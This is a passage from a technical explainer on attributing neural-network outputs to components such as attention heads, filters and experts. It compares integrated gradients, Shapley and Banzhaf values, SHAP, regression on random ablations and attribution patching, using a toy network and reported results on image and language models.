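Gradient times activation uses only the slope at the actual point, which makes it IG with a single step. With a nonzero reference, it becomes the gradient times the change in activation, which interpretability researchers call attribution patching. For 3BC², the slope is 3C² = 3 with respect to B and 6BC = 6 with respect to C. The two scores sum to 9 for a term whose value is 3 because the curve gets steeper, so its slope at the end is higher than its average slope. For D and E, the slope is zero because D + E is 2 and the cap is at 1.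 The total is 11 because the method adds 6 surplus units for B and C and misses 5 for D and E.

IG averages each component's slope as all the components rise together from 0 to 1. When every component is at α, the slope is 3α² for B and 6α² for C, so their averages are 1 and 2. For D and E, the slope is 5 until α reaches one half, when the two together hit the cap and the slope drops to 0. The average is 2.5 for each.

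Shapley values come from switching components fully on, one at a time, and averaging each component's contribution over all possible orders. Whichever of B and C comes second gets all 3 units, so each averages 1.5. Whichever of D and E comes first gets all 5 units, so each averages 2.5. Single removal gives D and E a score of zero because it corresponds only to the orders in which the component comes last.

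The last two columns each total 10, or 100% of the gap between the actual and fully ablated runs, because both methods follow the output from 0 to 10 and credit each change in it to the component that was changed. The other two columns use only the output's slope at the actual run or the effect of removing one component from that run.

### Why the two complete methods disagree

IG and the Shapley value differ only for B and C. The Shapley value sets each component to either 0 or 1, where C² equals C, so it treats B and C the same. IG also uses values in between, where C² differs from C.

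One can move gradually from Shapley values to IG by cutting B and C into m equal slices each, treating every slice as a separate player, and adding up the scores of each component's slices. With one slice per component, C gets its Shapley value of 1.5. With two it gets 1.75, and in general it gets 2 − 1/(2m), which approaches the IG score of 2 as m grows. This happens because, when many small slices are added in random order, about the same fraction of every component is in place at any moment, so the network stays close to the straight line that IG uses.

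Robert Aumann and Shapley worked out this limit in 1974 for games with a continuum of tiny players. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, identify IG with the Aumann-Shapley method. IG therefore does not approximate the Shapley value of whole components, and a more accurate integral would give C a score closer to 2, not to 1.5.

The formal requirements don't settle which of the two is right either. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in their original IG paper that only path methods satisfy completeness and linearity, give irrelevant inputs a score of zero, and give equal scores to networks that compute the same function. Lundstrom and colleagues found that this claim relies on a theorem about sharing costs, in which more demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but neural networks don't obey these restrictions.

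Lundstrom and colleagues repair the result for smooth functions by also requiring that no score be negative if moving any input towards its actual value never lowers the output. The remaining methods average over paths that never turn back. IG uses the diagonal path, and the Shapley value averages over paths that switch one component at a time. Conductance can violate the added requirement, as it did when it gave P a score of −1. The choice between IG and the Shapley value therefore depends on whether partly active components are relevant to the question. The Shapley value is a closer match for understanding ablations, which switch components fully off.

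### SHAP and DeepSHAP

SHAP estimates Shapley values, and by default its players are the features of one input, such as words, pixels or table columns. An absent feature takes its value from a background example, and SHAP averages the model's output over many such examples. Bilodeau and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee's original definition draws the absent features from examples consistent with the features still present, but the most common implementation draws them independently of those features.

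The difference also matters for components. If a sixth component always had the same value as A but did not appear in the formula, independent replacement would give it a score of zero. The conditional version would split A's credit equally between the two, because knowing the sixth component's value reveals A's. The independent version is appropriate for measuring what the network's parts do.

To score heads instead of tokens, an analyst has to fix the prompt and write a function that takes 144 gates, one per head, and returns the logit difference. SHAP can then treat the gates as features, with all gates open as the actual input and all gates closed as the background. Another option is to cut the network at one layer and treat that layer's activations as the input to the rest. A component that is "on" then always has its value from the normal run, whereas with gates, a late head that is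 "on" computes its output from whatever the earlier heads have supplied.

DeepSHAP is a faster variant of SHAP for neural networks. It compares the actual run with a reference run and passes credit backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Suppose a hidden unit has a credit of 6 and its value is 3 higher in the actual run than in the reference run. An input that accounts for 1 of that 3 gets a third of the credit, which is 2, and the other inputs share the remaining 4. If the hidden unit has the same value in both runs, no credit passes through it. The total credit is the same at every layer, so stopping at a hidden layer gives a complete set of scores for its units.

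*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) extends this procedure to chains of separate models. For example, a bank's loan model may use a credit score that another company's model produces. The bank can compute how much the score contributed to its model's output, and the other company can divide that contribution among the inputs to its own model, without either sharing its model.

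The results are only approximate Shapley values. For example, if the output is 5 × min(1, u + v), with u = 1, v = 3 and a reference of zero, the sum rises by 4 and the output by 5. This rule therefore gives 1.25 to u and 3.75 to v, as does IG. But either input alone is enough to reach the cap, so the exact Shapley values are 2.5 each. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and accept it in return for speed.

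Chen and colleagues also recommend computing the scores against many reference examples and averaging them, whereas the earlier DeepSHAP used a single average example. The choice of examples changes what the scores measure. In a model that predicts 15-year mortality, age and gender mattered a great deal for a 74-year-old man when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with older men, gender no longer mattered and physical activity mattered much more. An attention head's score likewise depends on the prompts used to compute its reference activations.

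### What completeness guarantees

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the difference in output between the actual and reference runs. This also helps check a calculation. If IG scores don't add up to that difference, the sum used to approximate the integral probably had too few points.

Completeness doesn't determine the individual scores. Giving each of the five components 2 units satisfies it, and so does giving all 10 to A. IG and the Shapley value avoid such results because of their other properties, but they still disagree about B and C. Completeness also allows shares such as 400% and −300% when components oppose each other.

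Most importantly, a component's score doesn't predict the effect of removing that component, even when the scores are complete. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the scores of all the neurons in a layer sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer, but the scores of only some of them don't sum to the effect of ablating just those neurons. In the toy network, IG gives B and D a combined score of 3.5, but removing both lowers the output by 3. IG and the Shapley value both give D a score of 2.5, but removing D alone doesn't change the output.

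A score of zero can also mislead. Suppose the output is X × (1 − 2Y) and both components are 1, so the output is −1. X raises the output by 1 when Y is off and lowers it by 1 when Y is on. Its IG score and Shapley value are both zero, but removing X from the network raises the output from −1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

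### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general limit on complete methods. Someone wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes by up to some distance δ from its actual value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The person has to choose between two candidate behaviours using only the attribution scores. The theorem has these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete, and it is linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have in its own function alone.
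- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference includes values outside the range in question.
- The possible models include ones that show either behaviour inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size with the common ReLU activation satisfy this.

Under these conditions, sensitivity plus specificity is at most 1 for any decision rule, and flipping a coin already achieves 1. Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers when one behaviour is true, and specificity is the rate when the other is true, each measured on the model where the rule does worst.

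The proof changes the model outside the region the question is about. For example, a single component might have an actual value of 1 and a reference value of 0. In one network, the output rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the component goes from 0 to 1. In another, it rises to 3 at the halfway point and then falls steadily to 2. Any complete method gives the component a score of 2 in both networks, but reducing the component by 10% lowers the first output to 1.8 and raises the second to 2.2. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair of networks exists for any two behaviours and any score.

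Whether this result applies to an ablation depends on the replacement value. Suppose an analyst computes IG with zero as the reference, then uses the scores to predict the effect of replacing a component with its mean, 0.5. The theorem covers this case. The ablation would lower the output by 1 in the first network above and raise it by 1 in the second, although the scores are equal. If the ablation instead sets the component to the reference value, the theorem's second condition fails because the range includes the reference. In a network without interactions, every complete and linear method then predicts the effect of the ablation exactly.

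When components interact, scores can still fail for a different reason, since two components with the same score can have different removal effects. D has a score of 2.5 and a removal effect of 0. An independent component that added 2.5 to the output would have the same score under both IG and the Shapley value but a removal effect of 2.5, so no rule that uses only the score can distinguish it from D.

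The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived examples. First, they prove that in a very simple family of one-variable models, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the gradient at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and tested whether attribution scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. All of these tests used input features and small changes, so they are only indirect evidence about removing attention heads.

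They propose defining the question precisely and then querying the model. This can take many evaluations. Their example needs about 20,000 to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. For a single component and a fixed replacement value, one ablation run answers the question exactly.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their own method, Matryoshka Attribution, which trains one score per component. At each step it draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components active, replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. Adding a constant to every score leaves the selection unchanged, so the sum of the scores is arbitrary and the method is not complete. It is not linear either, because a component trained on its own has no others to be ranked against and keeps its starting score of zero.

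The theorem doesn't apply to such an ordering, but this alone doesn't show that the ordering is accurate, since many useless methods are also neither complete nor linear. Arora and colleagues rely more on a second argument, that training directly on the task is what Bilodeau and colleagues asked for. The two approaches are also more similar than this argument suggests. With plain gradient descent, the scores after the first training step are, on average, almost exactly a weighted form of IG on gates, shifted so that they sum to zero. Further training can then correct errors that IG would leave. However, the final scores only rank the components and don't give any of them a percentage of the output.

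## Experiments that remove many components at once

D has a single-removal effect of zero because E is always present to compensate. If an experiment removes random sets of components, E is sometimes missing too, and removing D then changes the output. The two main ways to score each component from such runs are to fit a regression to the outputs and to estimate its Shapley value by averaging its effect over random orders of removal.

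### Regression on random ablations

COAR (component attribution via regression), a method by Shah and colleagues, scores a network's components for a single example, such as one image.

1. Choose the share of components to remove in each run, for instance 5%.
2. Draw a random set of that size, set the weights of its members to zero, run the network on the example and record the output measure.
3. Repeat this with thousands of other random sets.
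4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were present.
5. Read each component's regression weight as its contribution.

The fitted model is

predicted output = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

where xᵢ is 1 if component i was kept and 0 if it was removed. According to this model, removing a set of components lowers the output by the sum of their weights. Shah and colleagues applied the method to three image classifiers, with the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival as the output measure.

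| Network | Components | Share removed per run | Ablated runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |

Each run of the ResNet-50 removes 1,136 filters. Over 100,000 runs, each filter is removed about 5,000 times, always with a different set of others, so the effects of those others largely average out.

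To test the weights, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets of components to remove, predicted the output for each set and compared the predictions with the measured outputs. On the ResNet-50 with 5% of filters removed, the average correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for adding up single-removal effects. Conductance and internal influence, the two scores based on integrated gradients, had lower correlations than either. On the ResNet-18, COAR's correlation was 0.74 for sets of the size used in fitting, 0.70 with 12.5% removed and 0.68 with 15% removed.

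A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for at most 42% of the variance between sets. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every weight would leave the result unchanged. The test therefore shows that COAR is fairly good at telling more damaging sets from less damaging ones, but it doesn't show whether the weights are the right size, which matters for percentages.

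COAR also had an advantage over single removal because the test removed the same share of filters as the runs used for fitting. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of weights with 5% of filters removed and another with 10% removed, and each set predicted best when the test removed a share close to the one used to fit it. COAR still did better than single removal at every share they tested.

The method also works on language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors, and the output was the correct-token margin averaged over all the tokens of a short story. With 200,000 runs per story, the average correlation over 1,000 stories was 0.89 with 1% of components removed, 0.85 with 2.5% and 0.83 with 5%. Phi-2 was tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and its 55,552 components were blocks of ten weight vectors each. Its correlations were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58 when the same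 percentages were removed. GPT-2's correlations may be higher partly because an average over a whole story varies more smoothly than the margin of one answer.

Random sets are an easy test in one respect, because they rarely contain any particular combination of components. Shah and colleagues therefore also chose sets deliberately. They took a photograph that the ResNet-50 had classified as a keyboard instead of a ballpoint pen, and looked for filters whose weights were strongly negative for this image compared with 50 random images. Removing three of the 22,720 filters corrected the answer. The same method corrected every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. So the weights are accurate enough to find small sets of filters that work against the correct answer for one image and have little effect on most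 others.

### Why the share removed matters

Suppose an experimenter keeps each component independently with probability p. Whether component i is present then has no relation to which others are present, so its regression weight, given enough runs, is simply a difference between two averages:

wᵢ = average output with i present − average output with i absent

The weight of component i is the average effect of adding i to a network in which each other component is present with probability p. In the toy network, B adds 3 if C is present and nothing otherwise, so its weight is 3p. D adds 5 if E is absent and nothing otherwise, so its weight is 5(1 − p).

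| Component | Formula | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3p | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 3p | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| D | 5(1 − p) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| E | 5(1 − p) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Total | 12 − 4p | 8.4 | 10 | 11 |

As p approaches 1, the weights approach the single-removal effects of 2, 3, 3, 0 and 0. As p approaches 0, they approach the effects of switching on each component alone, which are 2, 0, 0, 5 and 5. Removing more components raises the weights of those that have substitutes and lowers the weights of those that need partners. All these weights are correct, but they describe the network with different fractions of its components removed.

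Averaging the regression weights over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley values. To see why, suppose each component arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When component i arrives at time p, each other component has already arrived with probability p. On average, adding i at that moment changes the output by its regression weight for that p. Since random arrival times put the components in a random order, averaging over all times also averages over all orders, which is how Shapley values are defined.

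In the toy network, the weights at p = 0.5 equal the Shapley values because no interaction involves more than two components, which makes every weight a linear function of p. If the output were 3 times the product of three components, each would have a weight of 0.75 at p = 0.5 and a Shapley value of 1. Game theorists call the weight at p = 0.5 the Banzhaf value. Conversion formulas in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) show that it differs from the Shapley value only through interactions among three or more components. Banzhaf values need not add up to the full change in output. In the three-component example, they total 2.25, while the output changes by 3.

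COAR removes exactly the same number of components in every run, so whether one component is kept isn't independent of the others. In a large network this barely affects the averages, but it leaves the overall level of the weights undetermined. For example, removing one component at a time from the toy network gives outputs of 8, 7, 7, 10 and 10. The weights 2, 3, 3, 0 and 0 with an intercept of 2 fit these outputs perfectly, and so do the weights 3, 4, 4, 1 and 1 with an intercept of −2. Settling on one set of weights requires either a run with a different number removed, such as the intact run, or an extra rule in the fitting procedure, such as a penalty on large weights.

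Both solutions give the same differences between components and the same predictions for sets of equal size, but A's share of the total is 25% in one and 23% in the other. In a network with 22,720 filters, adding 0.001 to every weight would change the sum of the weights by almost 23 logits.

The share of components removed also has a practical upper limit, because a network that has lost too many parts no longer resembles the original. Shah and colleagues found that removing 15% of the components clearly lowered the accuracy of their ResNets, though not of their vision transformer. They chose 5% and 10% partly for this reason.

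Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, went much further and removed 75% of the heads in each run, but their ablation was milder. They replaced only what a head reads from the image, using averages from 100 other images, and left its processing of the text unchanged. They showed ten vision-language models a photograph, asked for the main object in a single word, and measured the logit of the answer.

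Removing heads one at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the images, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit. Linear regression on 10,000 ablated runs per image did much better, explaining between 77% and 92% of the variance in held-out runs, depending on the model. The regression weights also changed little when the question was reworded. Across nine rephrasings, their cosine similarity with the original weights was between 0.91 and 0.97.

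Kim and colleagues then varied the share of heads removed from 12.5% to 87.5%. At each share, they ranked the heads by weight and counted how many of the top heads they had to restore to a fully ablated model to recover 80% of the answer's logit, and how many they had to remove from the intact model to bring the logit below 20%. Both tests took fewer heads at shares above 50%, and the results were similar across those higher shares.

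They attribute this to reduced interference between heads when many are removed together. The formulas above suggest a more specific explanation. With three quarters of the components missing, D and E move to the top of the toy ranking, because switching on D in an empty network restores half the output. At p = 0.9, B and C are at the top, although switching on either alone restores nothing. Removing D and E from the intact network lowers the output by 5 units, while removing B and C lowers it by 3. Removing a high share of the components therefore suits a model in which many heads can stand in for each other, as seems to be the case here. It would be a poor choice for finding heads that work only together.

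### Shapley values from random orderings

To estimate Shapley values, an experimenter removes all the components one after another in a random order, and averages each one's effect over many orders. In the toy network, the order A, B, C, D, E takes the output from 10 to 8, 5, 5, 5 and 0, so the recorded effects are 2, 3, 0, 0 and 5. The effects add up to 10 for any order, so even an estimate from one order satisfies completeness, and the experimenter can't use completeness to check whether the sample is large enough. D's effect is 0 in half of all orders and 5 in the other half, which gives its estimate a standard error of 0.25 after 100 orders and about 0.08 after 1,000.

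In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this approach to large image networks. They scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 by their contribution to its accuracy on ImageNet, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference.

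They used two shortcuts to make the calculation feasible, each of which reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. In the first, they stopped working through an ordering once accuracy fell below a threshold and recorded an effect of zero for every filter still in place. In the second, they concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was uncertain and stopped measuring the rest early. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the ranking from the second shortcut had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from ordinary sampling.

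Neither shortcut carries over easily to dividing a single output among components. Stopping early is reasonable for accuracy, because a network with few filters left gets almost everything wrong and can't get much worse, but a logit difference has no such lower limit. In the toy ordering above, stopping when the output reaches 5 would miss the entire contribution of the D and E term. Concentrating on the top 100 also leaves the other scores imprecise, which matters if many small contributions make up a large part of the total.

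Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied a more general version, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, to the large language model Mixtral 8x7B. The model has 32 layers with eight experts each, 256 in total, and uses two experts per layer for each token. They sampled 1,000 orderings and scored every expert on nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, identifying each of five languages, and naming capital cities.

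The early layers were important for all nine tasks, and largely the same experts contributed to each. In later layers, experts that contributed to one arithmetic task tended to contribute to the others, but not to the language tasks or the capitals. Removing one expert in an early layer reduced the average accuracy of 87.8% by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer caused no significant drop.

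Dixit and colleagues also checked the arithmetic scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved about 65% of them. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, roughly as much as removing a single high-scoring one, while removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero. Removing only the lowest-scoring expert raised accuracy slightly, but removing the bottom five reduced it by 4%, so a low score doesn't reliably show that an expert is useless.

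These Mixtral scores measure average performance on sets of questions, not which experts produced a particular answer. But the method can also explain individual outputs. Dixit and colleagues used it on a network that generates images of faces, computing the contribution of each of its 1,987 filters to every pixel and colour channel of 32 faces. Each pixel value is a separate output measure, but they don't need separate experiments, because one ablated run produces a whole image and the subtraction can be done pixel by pixel. Likewise, one set of ablated runs can explain the logit of every token.

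Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, while filters in later layers contributed to edges and textures. The three filters in the last layer supplied red, green and blue. The researchers grouped filters with similar contributions and removed whole groups. Without the group that contributed to brown hair, the network produced a blond person. Without the group for teeth, an open smile became a closed one. When they removed the groups for both eyes and teeth, a dark patch appeared around the eyes. A map of pixel contributions can identify the filters that produce the teeth, but it doesn't predict the closed lips that appear without them, because the lips depend on how the remaining filters respond.

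### The cost of joint removal

Shapley sampling takes a lot of computation because each ordering requires one run per component. For Mixtral, 1,000 orderings of 256 experts meant running about 256,000 ablated versions of the model on the test questions, which took just under nine days on one Nvidia A100 processor. Removing each expert once would take a thousandth of that time, or about 13 minutes.

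Regression makes fuller use of each run, because every run provides information about all the components. When Shah and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of five, the correlation on the ResNet-18 fell only from 0.70 to 0.65. On the ResNet-50, COAR with a fifth of its runs (20,000) was still more accurate than single removal, which takes 22,720. Even so, explaining many outputs this way is slow. Kim and colleagues needed 0.81 hours of processor time per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B, or about 160 hours for 200 images.

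Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduced the number of runs to between 100 and 400 by assuming that only a few heads matter for a given skill. They removed a few per cent of the heads in each run, measured accuracy, and fitted a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. If the assumption holds and the effects of removing heads are additive, the number of runs needed grows with the number of important heads and only slowly with the total number of heads.

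In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, removing the five heads found with 100 runs lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 40.6 percentage points. With 300 runs, the average drop was 52.4 points. In a separate comparison, testing every head once and removing the five with the largest individual effects lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. Removing the head with the largest effect, retesting all the others, and repeating this until five were gone lowered it by 55.4 points but took 5,120 runs. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

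The method is good at finding damaging sets of heads, but the individual scores are rough. With 100 runs, it found on average only half of the top two heads in the one-by-one ranking and a fifth of the top ten. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads account for most of the damage, so the ranking below them is mostly noise. Each score is also based on very few measurements, because each head is removed only about twice when 100 runs each remove 2% of heads.

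Any particular pair of heads would almost never be removed together, so two heads that back each other up would still go undetected, as they do when heads are removed one at a time. The penalty also sets most heads' weights to zero by design, so the weights can't serve as a full list of percentages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, used the same regression on Qwen3-4B only to rank groups of heads, and they mention possible interactions between groups.

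The methods differ in what they explain as well as in cost.

| Study and model | Components | Ablated runs | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | The margin on one image |
| Shah and colleagues, GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 200,000 | The average margin over one story |
| Kim and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 heads | 10,000 | The answer's logit on one image |
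| Dixit and colleagues, Mixtral | 256 experts | About 256,000 | Average performance on each task |
| Bair and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 heads | 100 to 300 | Average accuracy on 100 questions |

### What a linear score misses

More runs remove some of a regression's error, but some remains because the network isn't linear. In the toy network, the best linear model explains 71% of the variance in the output at p = 0.5 and 86% at p = 0.9. But at p = 0.9 it predicts that removing both D and E from the intact network will lower the output by 1, when the output actually falls by 5. This error has little effect on the explained variance because D and E are both missing in only 1% of the runs. When COAR removes 5% of a ResNet's filters, any particular pair is missing in about 0.25% of runs. A good result on random sets is therefore weak evidence about a specific set of backups.

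Butler and colleagues measured how much including interactions improves predictions. Their method, ProxySPEX, also starts from random ablations, but it fits a series of small decision trees to the results. A tree can represent a rule such as "if B is missing, C makes no difference". The method then extracts the most important interactions from the trees. It relies on their observation, from masking parts of a model's input, that when a group of three parts has a strong joint effect, smaller groups within it usually do too. On four datasets of text and images, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% better than linear methods at predicting the effects of masking. With more runs, ProxySPEX continued to improve after the linear fit had stopped improving, which suggests that interactions caused much of the linear fit's remaining error.

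The ProxySPEX paper also applies its method to the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice questions about US history. The experiment covered three consecutive layers at a time, near the start, middle and end of the model, and used either ProxySPEX or linear regression to select which heads to keep. At each of three levels of pruning, the model was more accurate on new questions with the heads selected using ProxySPEX. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in the deeper layers.

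The output measure may explain part of this. Counting correct answers can make heads look redundant even when their effects on the logits simply add up. Kim and colleagues fitted linear models to the logits for single images, and these left only 8% to 23% of the variance unexplained even with three quarters of the heads ablated. However, they studied a different task and used a milder ablation.

Bair and colleagues argue that modelling interactions is unnecessary for finding the few heads that matter most. In their comparison, removing five heads chosen by linear regression after 300 runs lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 41.1 points, and removing five chosen by ProxySPEX after 500 runs lowered it by 41.9. The linear regression covered all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX covered only the 96 heads in three middle layers. However, Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 runs of ProxySPEX for each group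 of layers, ten times as many. They also found that modelling interactions helped with a harder task than choosing the five heads whose removal does the most damage, namely deciding which of many weaker heads a model can lose together.

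## Checking gradient and SHAP scores against measured removals

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs that ablation needs. To find out how much accuracy they lose by doing so, researchers measure the effect of removing each component on its own and check how closely the gradient scores match it. Even perfectly matching scores would be zero for D and E in the toy network, because removing either one alone has no measured effect.

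### Early comparisons

When Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance in 2018, they compared it with ablation. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters in an image classifier with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and correlated their conductance scores with the resulting drops in the predicted class's logit. They did the same with three other scores, then ran a similar test on a network that rates the sentiment of a text.

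| Score | Correlation, image classifier | Correlation, sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Internal influence did badly on text because one of the scaling terms it leaves out was mostly negative in the sentiment model, so many of its scores had the wrong sign.

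Dhamdhere and colleagues call the high correlations of gradient × activation partly an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. This objection is fair if the aim is to divide the output among the filters, but the resemblance is an advantage when predicting the effect of removing a single filter.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested joint removal instead. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons that had moved furthest from their reference values, reset them to those values, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. They tested conductance, which they call neuron integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backward through the network and is the basis of DeepSHAP. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than conductance's in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT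 took 15 seconds, while conductance took 564 seconds with ten integration points.

DeepLIFT's accuracy advantage came from an extra rule for certain layers. With only the proportional rule described earlier for DeepSHAP, its errors were almost the same as those of conductance and of the gradient times the change in activation. That product doesn't satisfy completeness, so completeness gave no clear advantage in predicting the effect of removing part of a layer.

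### Why attribution patching goes wrong

Attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, is now the usual shortcut for language models. It scores every component using two forward passes, one on the normal prompt and one on the prompt that supplies the replacement values, and one backward pass for the gradients.

The method assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the replacement value. A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out:

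measured effect = slope × change + ½ × curvature × change² + remainder

For component C in the toy network, the slope is 6 and ablation changes C by −1, so the first-order estimate is −6. The slope falls as C falls, with a curvature of 6, so the second-order term is ½ × 6 × (−1)² = +3. The two terms add up to −3, the true effect. The sum is exact because the formula has no power of C above C².

An attention head's activation is a list of numbers, so its change is a vector δ and the curvature is a matrix H, called the Hessian. The second-order term becomes ½δᵀHδ. H is usually too large to compute in full, but computing Hδ requires only one more backward pass.

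Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this term to detect unreliable estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

reliability score = |½δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

A high score means low reliability, despite the score's name. C's score is 3/6 = 0.5, which correctly indicates an error half as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But this rule flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score worked much better without the quarter of components that had the smallest effects.

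One head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names had the seventh-largest measured effect on the John-and-Mary task. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. Adding the second-order term moved the head up to 12th.

### Downstream and local curvature

Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the nonlinear function at the patched component. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises later, as the change passes through the rest of the network. In three model families, they compared the local curvature of MLP neurons with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

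This is good evidence against using local curvature alone, but it doesn't show that local curvature is unimportant. By the chain rule, a neuron's own curvature affects the output in proportion to how strongly the output depends on that neuron. The local formula Zhang and Wang tested, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out this factor, so it could fail even if the neuron's own function caused most of the error.

In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neurons patched just before their nonlinear function and 4.3% for neurons patched just after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so the nonlinear function probably accounts for much of the difference. Attention heads have no such function between the patched value and the residual stream, so the argument about downstream curvature is more convincing for them.

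### Second-order correction compared with IG

A single second-order correction can overshoot if the change in activation is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the change into K equal steps, recompute the slope and curvature at each step, and add the results. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

They compare this with a version of IG that moves one head at a time from its normal value to its replacement value while the other heads keep their normal values. For C, the slope 6C averages 3 as C alone goes from 0 to 1, which matches the measured effect. The joint path in the earlier comparison gave C a score of 2 because B was also changing. When IG moves one component at a time, it calculates the effect of removing each component alone, and its scores no longer add up to the full change in output.

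The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of all measured effects. The output measure was the log-probability of the correct token. For the John-and-Mary task, the replacement values came from a prompt with swapped names, and for the other two tasks, they came from a prompt with one random token. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a date range with a later year.

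| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John-and-Mary | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, John-and-Mary | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John-and-Mary | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
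| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction reduced error most on the John-and-Mary task, by 82%. On factual completion, it reduced error by only 8%, and the remaining error was nearly half the range of effects. An analyst who needs percentages for a factual answer couldn't rely on the scores with or without the correction.

The five-step correction and IG with ten points both take ten backward passes per head. The correction was significantly more accurate in two of nine model and task combinations, with no significant difference in the other seven. Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M the five-step correction beat IG with 35 points, using less than a third as many backward passes. But IG with ten points had a lower error than both, so this comparison overstates the correction's advantage over IG.

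One-at-a-time IG should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, but its error on Pythia-410M was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. The missing Taylor terms can't easily explain an error that stays this large. The output may change abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the measurements may not describe exactly the same intervention.

IG takes a lot of computation in larger models. At ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days of processor time per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for the one-step correction.

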